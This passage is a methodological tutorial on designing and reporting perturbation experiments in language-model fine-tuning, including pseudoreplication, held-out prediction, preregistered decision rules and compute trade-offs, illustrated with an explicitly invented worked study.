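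Averaging over seeds can also hide how individual models behave. On the original parentheses data, mean accuracy on the omitted sequences was 0.310, but most models counted and had low accuracy, while some checked nesting and had high accuracy. An experimenter who treated these differences as noise would describe an average model that hardly ever occurs. Biderman and colleagues argue that any study of a phenomenon across seeds involves deciding which differences to explain and which to average away, and that researchers should make this decision deliberately.

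Even agreement across many seeds is only correlational evidence. Biderman and colleagues describe how Chen and colleagues went further, using language models that fill in missing words. In ordinary runs, an internal representation of syntax appeared suddenly, and grammatical ability improved soon afterwards. Chen and colleagues then changed when the representation appeared, to test whether it caused the improvement. This manipulation gave evidence that the order of events in ordinary runs was not a coincidence.

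## A worked study that tests carry-over to ordinary updates

Suppose an experimenter has designed a weight change that weakens one internal feature of a language model, and has noticed that ordinary fine-tuning weakens the same feature. The study below tests whether fine-tuning does this by moving the weights in the direction of the designed change. All its results are invented, and its thresholds are examples.

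### The claim and the measurement

The model has a billion weights. The feature is a direction in its internal vectors that is active when a request is dangerous. Its strength $Q$ is the average activation on 500 dangerous requests minus the average on 500 harmless ones, scaled so that $Q$ is 100 at each starting checkpoint. The designed change reduces the part of the weight matrices' output that lies along that direction. This lowers $Q$ immediately by design, so the experimenter waits until both the changed run and its twin have trained for 200 more steps before comparing their values of $Q$.

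A similar outcome does not show that training reached it in the same way. In *Reader–Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs* (2026), researchers shuffled the output weights of a network's hidden units and resumed training. After three of the four shuffles, the loss ended within 0.004 nats of the control's, but the units' input and output weights were paired differently. Similarly, in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, refusals returned even though the edit was not reversed.

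Here, "weakens" means only that a fall in $Q$ shows the feature is less active on these requests. The model may still have the underlying knowledge, because *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) reports that a different prompt or brief retraining can restore abilities that seemed lost.

### The grid of 432 continuations

| Factor | Levels |
|---|---|
| Size | 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1 times the displacement of 100 ordinary steps |
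| Kind of direction | Designed, ordinary displacement, one optimizer step on a fresh batch, random |
| Draw | Three of each kind at each checkpoint |
| Checkpoint | Step 500 of three separate fine-tuning runs |
| Batch order | Three for each checkpoint |

Multiplying the number of levels of each factor gives 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 432 perturbed continuations. There are nine unperturbed continuations, one for each combination of checkpoint and batch order, and each is the twin of 48 perturbed ones.

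*Background Gradients Shape Memorization in Flow Matching* (2026) notes that matching gradients does not make the resulting updates match, so the experimenter measures the size of each change in the stored weights. At a learning rate of 0.00001, 100 Adam steps move a weight by at most about 0.001. The smallest version of an ordinary displacement therefore moves it by at most 0.000001, which is usually too small for bfloat16 to store.

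Each kind of direction needs several draws. The experimenter derives the designed direction three times, each from a separate set of prompts. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) used three training seeds but only one random subspace for its random control, so it could not show how much random subspaces differ.

The random directions test whether size alone explains the effect, but they imitate fine-tuning poorly. *Reuse or Relearn?* (2026) replaced fine-tuning updates to models of satellite data with random updates of the same length. The strongest patterns in the attention weights survived better under the random updates, with an average preservation score of 0.667, compared with 0.388 under the real ones.

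### Which observations are independent

The claim is about fine-tuning runs of this model. The study contains three such runs, so the sample size for this claim is three, not 432.

*What exactly is 'N' in cell culture and animal experiments?* (Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò, 2018) distinguishes the unit a conclusion is about, the unit that receives a treatment and the unit that is measured. As a general rule, genuine replicates must receive their treatments independently and must not influence one another. Counting repeated measurements as replicates is called *pseudoreplication*. Of the 200 animal studies the paper examined, 46% made this mistake and only 22% clearly replicated the right unit. *Experimental Designs for Preclinical Neuroscience Experiments* (Reynolds, 2026) gives a simple example. If all four mice in one cage receive drug A and all four in another receive drug B, the sample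 size is two cages, not eight mice.

In the grid, the draws and batch orders are repeats within a fine-tuning run, so they make each run's average more precise but don't increase the number of runs. Different sizes of the same nudge are not independent either, and an unusual twin shifts all 48 effects measured against it. Truong avoided another source of dependence by giving every checkpoint its own batch sequences, since a shared sequence would have affected all checkpoints in the same way.

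Suppose the designed nudge of size 0.1 changes $Q$ by −3.1, −4.6 and −3.7 points at the three checkpoints, for a mean of −3.8. The 95% interval from these three values is −5.7 to −1.9. If the 27 underlying continuations have a standard deviation of 0.9, treating them as independent gives an interval of −4.2 to −3.4, which is about five times too narrow.

More repeats cannot make up for having few runs. With $C$ checkpoints, $D$ draws and $O$ batch orders, the variance of the mean is approximately

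$$\frac{\sigma_C^2}{C}+\frac{\sigma_D^2}{CD}+\frac{\sigma_O^2}{CO},$$

where the three $\sigma$ values are the standard deviations between checkpoints, draws and orders. With values of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4, the grid gives a standard error of 0.46. Unlimited draws and orders would only reduce it to 0.40. Twelve checkpoints with one draw and one order each would reduce it to 0.27.

Lazic and colleagues warn that no later analysis, including a multilevel model, can correct for choosing the wrong replicate. Even the three runs here start from the same pretrained model, so the study cannot support a claim about language models in general.

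### How the feature responds

The table shows the mean change in $Q$, in points, after 200 steps.

| Direction | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designed | −0.04 | −0.40 | −3.8 | −24 |
| Ordinary displacement | −0.01 | −0.07 | −0.7 | −8 |
| Fresh-batch step | 0.00 | −0.02 | −0.3 | −2.5 |
| Random | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.02 | −0.2 |

In the designed row, the first value is below this example's noise floor of 0.05 points. The next two are nearly proportional to size, and a straight line through them has a slope of −38 points per unit. At full size the line predicts a change of −38 points, but the actual change is −24, so the prediction is 58% too large.

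The ordinary displacements have a slope of about −7 at small sizes and −8 at full size, so the response along them is close to proportional. On average, they move the weights by 0.06 units along the designed direction. That is about 1,900 times the overlap expected by chance in a model of this size, yet it should change $Q$ by only 0.06 × −38 = −2.3 points. Either most of the −8 has another source, or the effects of the separate components do not add.

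A single step on a fresh batch, scaled up to the same length as 100 real steps combined, has less than a third of their effect. This could happen if much of a single step is specific to its batch and cancels out over many steps. The random nudges have almost no effect at any size, so the length of a change alone does not weaken the feature.

### Predicting held-out ordinary updates

The grid contains only nudges, so the experimenter tests carry-over by training copies of each checkpoint on ordinary data. Each copy trains for 100 real steps on one of eight new blocks of data, such as code, recipes or legal text. These updates change the optimizer's state as well as the weights. Each copy then trains for 200 steps on the three shared batch orders and is compared with a twin that skipped the update. The learning rate stays constant throughout, so skipping an update does not shift the schedule.

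Let $c$ be the movement of a held-out update along the designed direction, in units of the 100-step displacement. If the same-route claim is true, its effect should be

$$\hat E = -38\,c.$$

The experimenter estimates the slope from sizes 0.01 and 0.1 at two checkpoints, uses it to predict the updates at the third, and repeats this until each checkpoint has been held out once. The three slopes differ slightly, but this example uses −38 for all of them. Liu and colleagues held out whole training seeds in the same way.

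Two baselines use the same continuations for fitting. One predicts the effect from the length of the update, and the other from the change in loss on general text immediately after the update. A designed direction that predicts the effect no better than these baselines adds little to the simpler measurements.

| Prediction based on | Mean predicted effect | Rank correlation at A | At B | At C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
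| Designed direction | −2.3 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| Update length | −12 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Change in loss | −4.1 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.50 |

The actual mean effect is −9.0 points. The designed direction ranks the updates fairly well at all three checkpoints but predicts only a quarter of the effect.

Update length comes closest to the right magnitude, but only by accident, because its slope is an average over the four kinds of direction in the grid. Without the designed nudges, the prediction would have been −3.3 instead of −12. Update length also ranks the updates poorly.

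Change in loss ranks them almost as well as the designed direction does. The mean difference in rank correlation is 0.11, with a 95% interval from −0.39 to +0.61, so it is unclear which is better. Detecting a difference of this size would take about 16 fine-tuning runs, assuming the same variation between checkpoints.

A more direct test of the route uses the same held-out updates. After the 100 steps, the experimenter makes a second copy of the model, subtracts the movement along the designed direction from it, and continues training both copies on the same batches.

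| Checkpoint | Full update | Designed component removed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −9.4 | −7.0 | −2.4 |
| B | −7.9 | −6.4 | −1.5 |
| C | −9.7 | −7.6 | −2.1 |

At checkpoint A, removing the component reduces the weakening from 9.4 to 7.0 points. The reduction is smallest at B, with C in between. The mean difference is −2.0 points (95% interval −3.1 to −0.9), close to the −2.3 predicted from the small nudges. The designed route therefore contributes to ordinary weakening but accounts for only 22% of it.

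The subtraction is itself a designed perturbation, so it shows what this component does once the rest of the update is in place. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* also mentions applying the steering again after fine-tuning to see whether the direction still controls the behaviour, but the researchers did not run this related test.

### Spreading the change over many steps

An ordinary displacement builds up over 100 steps, while a nudge is applied all at once. In the repeated-change arm, the study applies the designed change in 100 small pieces, one before each step, and compares the result with two one-off versions of the same total size.

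The pieces should follow the rhythm of ordinary training. If $m_j$ is the recorded length of the ordinary update at step $j$, then piece $j$ has the length

$$p_j = s\,\frac{m_j}{\sum_i m_i},$$

where $s$ is the total size. *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization* (2026) used a similar control, which replayed the update lengths of one run at every step but kept its own directions.

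*Stored in Optimizer State, Valued by Later Training* (2026) gives a way to reason about the result by writing the total change in behaviour as a sum over steps. Each term is the perturbation at that step multiplied by a value that depends on later training, so the same perturbation can have a positive, negative or zero effect. To first order, spreading a change over several steps gives a weighted average of the effects it would have had at each step. If those effects change steadily over time, the effect of the spread change should lie between those of an early and a late one-off change.

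| Total size | All before step 1 | Spread over 100 steps | All after step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −3.8 | −4.0 | −4.2 |
| 1 | −24 | −17 | −28 |

All the measurements come after step 200. At size 0.1, the effect of the spread version lies between those of the other two, so there is no sign that duration matters separately. At size 1, the spread version has a much smaller effect than either. The total size is the same, so size alone cannot explain the difference. Training may compensate for a gradual change as it happens, in which case a large one-off nudge would overstate the effect of a gradual one.

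This arm needs 108 continuations beyond the grid, because the version applied before step 1 is already there.

### Decision rules

The experimenter should write down the rules before seeing the results. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023) proposes a two-phase protocol, with the first phase before any model training or validation. In this study's first phase, the experimenter fixes the claim, the 200-step horizon, the sizes, the baselines and the thresholds in writing. Reynolds adds that one outcome must be primary. Here, that outcome is the difference made by removing the designed component.

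The experimenter fits the slope, then makes a second record of the slope and the analysis code before looking at the held-out updates. Any pilot uses a separate fine-tuning run. Truong uses "preregistered" only for choices fixed before any data and "frozen" for choices made after a pilot.

| Outcome | Rule |
|---|---|
| Magnitude carries over | The sign and ranking rules hold, and the mean prediction error is below 25% of the actual effect |
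| Only sign or ranking carries over | Sign: removing the designed component makes the weakening smaller. Ranking: the sign rule also holds, and the designed direction ranks updates better than both baselines |
| The effect stays local | The designed nudge weakens the feature, but its component changes the ordinary effect by less than 0.5 points either way |
| The test cannot tell | Anything else |

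Each rule requires the whole confidence interval to lie on the required side of its threshold. The experimenter tests sign, then ranking, then magnitude, and stops at the first failure. This procedure keeps the overall error rate at 5% without dividing that 5% among the tests. If the component has a detectable effect smaller than 0.5 points, the outcome counts as local.

In the invented results, the sign rule holds and the ranking rule fails, so the sign carries over to ordinary updates. The same route does not explain fine-tuning in general, because 78% of the weakening remains without the designed component.

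A non-significant result is not enough to show that an effect stays local. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) recommends two one-sided tests, which check whether the data exclude effects beyond a chosen bound in each direction. Both tests are significant at the 5% level only if the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −0.5 and +0.5.

This study could not have reached that conclusion with three checkpoints. The differences between them give a 90% interval of ±0.77 around the mean, which would be too wide even if the mean were exactly zero. Five checkpoints could be enough, but only if the mean were very close to zero. An experimenter who expects a local effect should do this calculation before training.

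With three checkpoints, the intervals also depend heavily on the assumption that the differences are normally distributed. An exact sign-flip test does not need this assumption, but its two-sided p-value cannot fall below 0.25 with three runs or 0.03 with six.

### When compute is short

The grid and its twins take 88,200 training steps, the held-out updates take 31,200, and the repeated-change arm takes 21,600. The total is 141,000 steps, as many as in 141 fine-tuning runs of 1,000 steps each.

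| Cut | Grid continuations left | Claim given up |
|---|---|---|
| Size 0.001 | 324 | The response is proportional down to the smallest size |
| Fresh-batch steps | 324 | One ordinary step resembles a longer stretch |
| Two of three draws | 144 | The result holds for other directions of the same kind |
| Two of three batch orders | 144 | The effect does not depend on one batch sequence |
| Two of three checkpoints | 144 | The result holds for other fine-tuning runs |
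| Repeated-change arm | 432 | A gradual change acts like a sudden one |
| Held-out updates | 432 | The effect carries over at all |

If the study has to be cut down, the smallest perturbation size is the easiest part to drop because its effects cannot be distinguished from noise. The held-out updates should be cut last, since the rest of the study covers only designed perturbations.

A better way to reduce compute is to use more fine-tuning runs and fewer repeats. With one draw and one batch order per checkpoint, twelve checkpoints need 192 perturbed continuations and 12 twins in total. Including nine extra fine-tuning runs to step 500, this takes 45,300 steps, about half as many as the original 432-run grid. It also gives a more precise average, so it is a better test of the claim. The original grid is better for finding out where the variation comes from, because the smaller design gives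 each checkpoint its own draw and batch order and so can't separate their effects from differences between checkpoints.

### What to disclose

A reader needs the following information to judge the result:

- The exact claim, the model, the ordinary updates it covers and the run used for comparison.
- The number of fine-tuning runs, checkpoints, draws, batch orders and continuations, and which number the intervals use. In the survey by Lazic and colleagues, 32% of papers gave too little information to identify the sample size.
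- The result at every checkpoint as well as the mean.
- The size of each perturbation as stored, and the number format. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) also advises giving any measure of an update's rank beside the value for a random matrix of the same shape.
- The overlap between the designed direction and ordinary updates, both in absolute terms and relative to chance.
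- The noise floor and the result of rerunning an unperturbed continuation.
- How the experimenter kept the held-out data separate, including a search for duplicate documents. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* argues that current reporting standards often fail to deal with leakage from test data into model fitting.
- How the baselines were fitted, with their results beside those of the main prediction.
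- Every registered prediction with its threshold, observed value and outcome. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) does this in one table, which includes a prediction that failed.
- The smallest effect the study could have detected, or the equivalence bounds, beside every null result.
- The date of each design choice and any later change. Liu and colleagues, for example, state that they refined their cross-seed analysis after collecting part of the data and did not preregister it.
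- The code, the saved results and any abandoned analyses. Truong provides a file that links each reported result to its script and data, with a hash for each, and lists the versions that later ones replaced.
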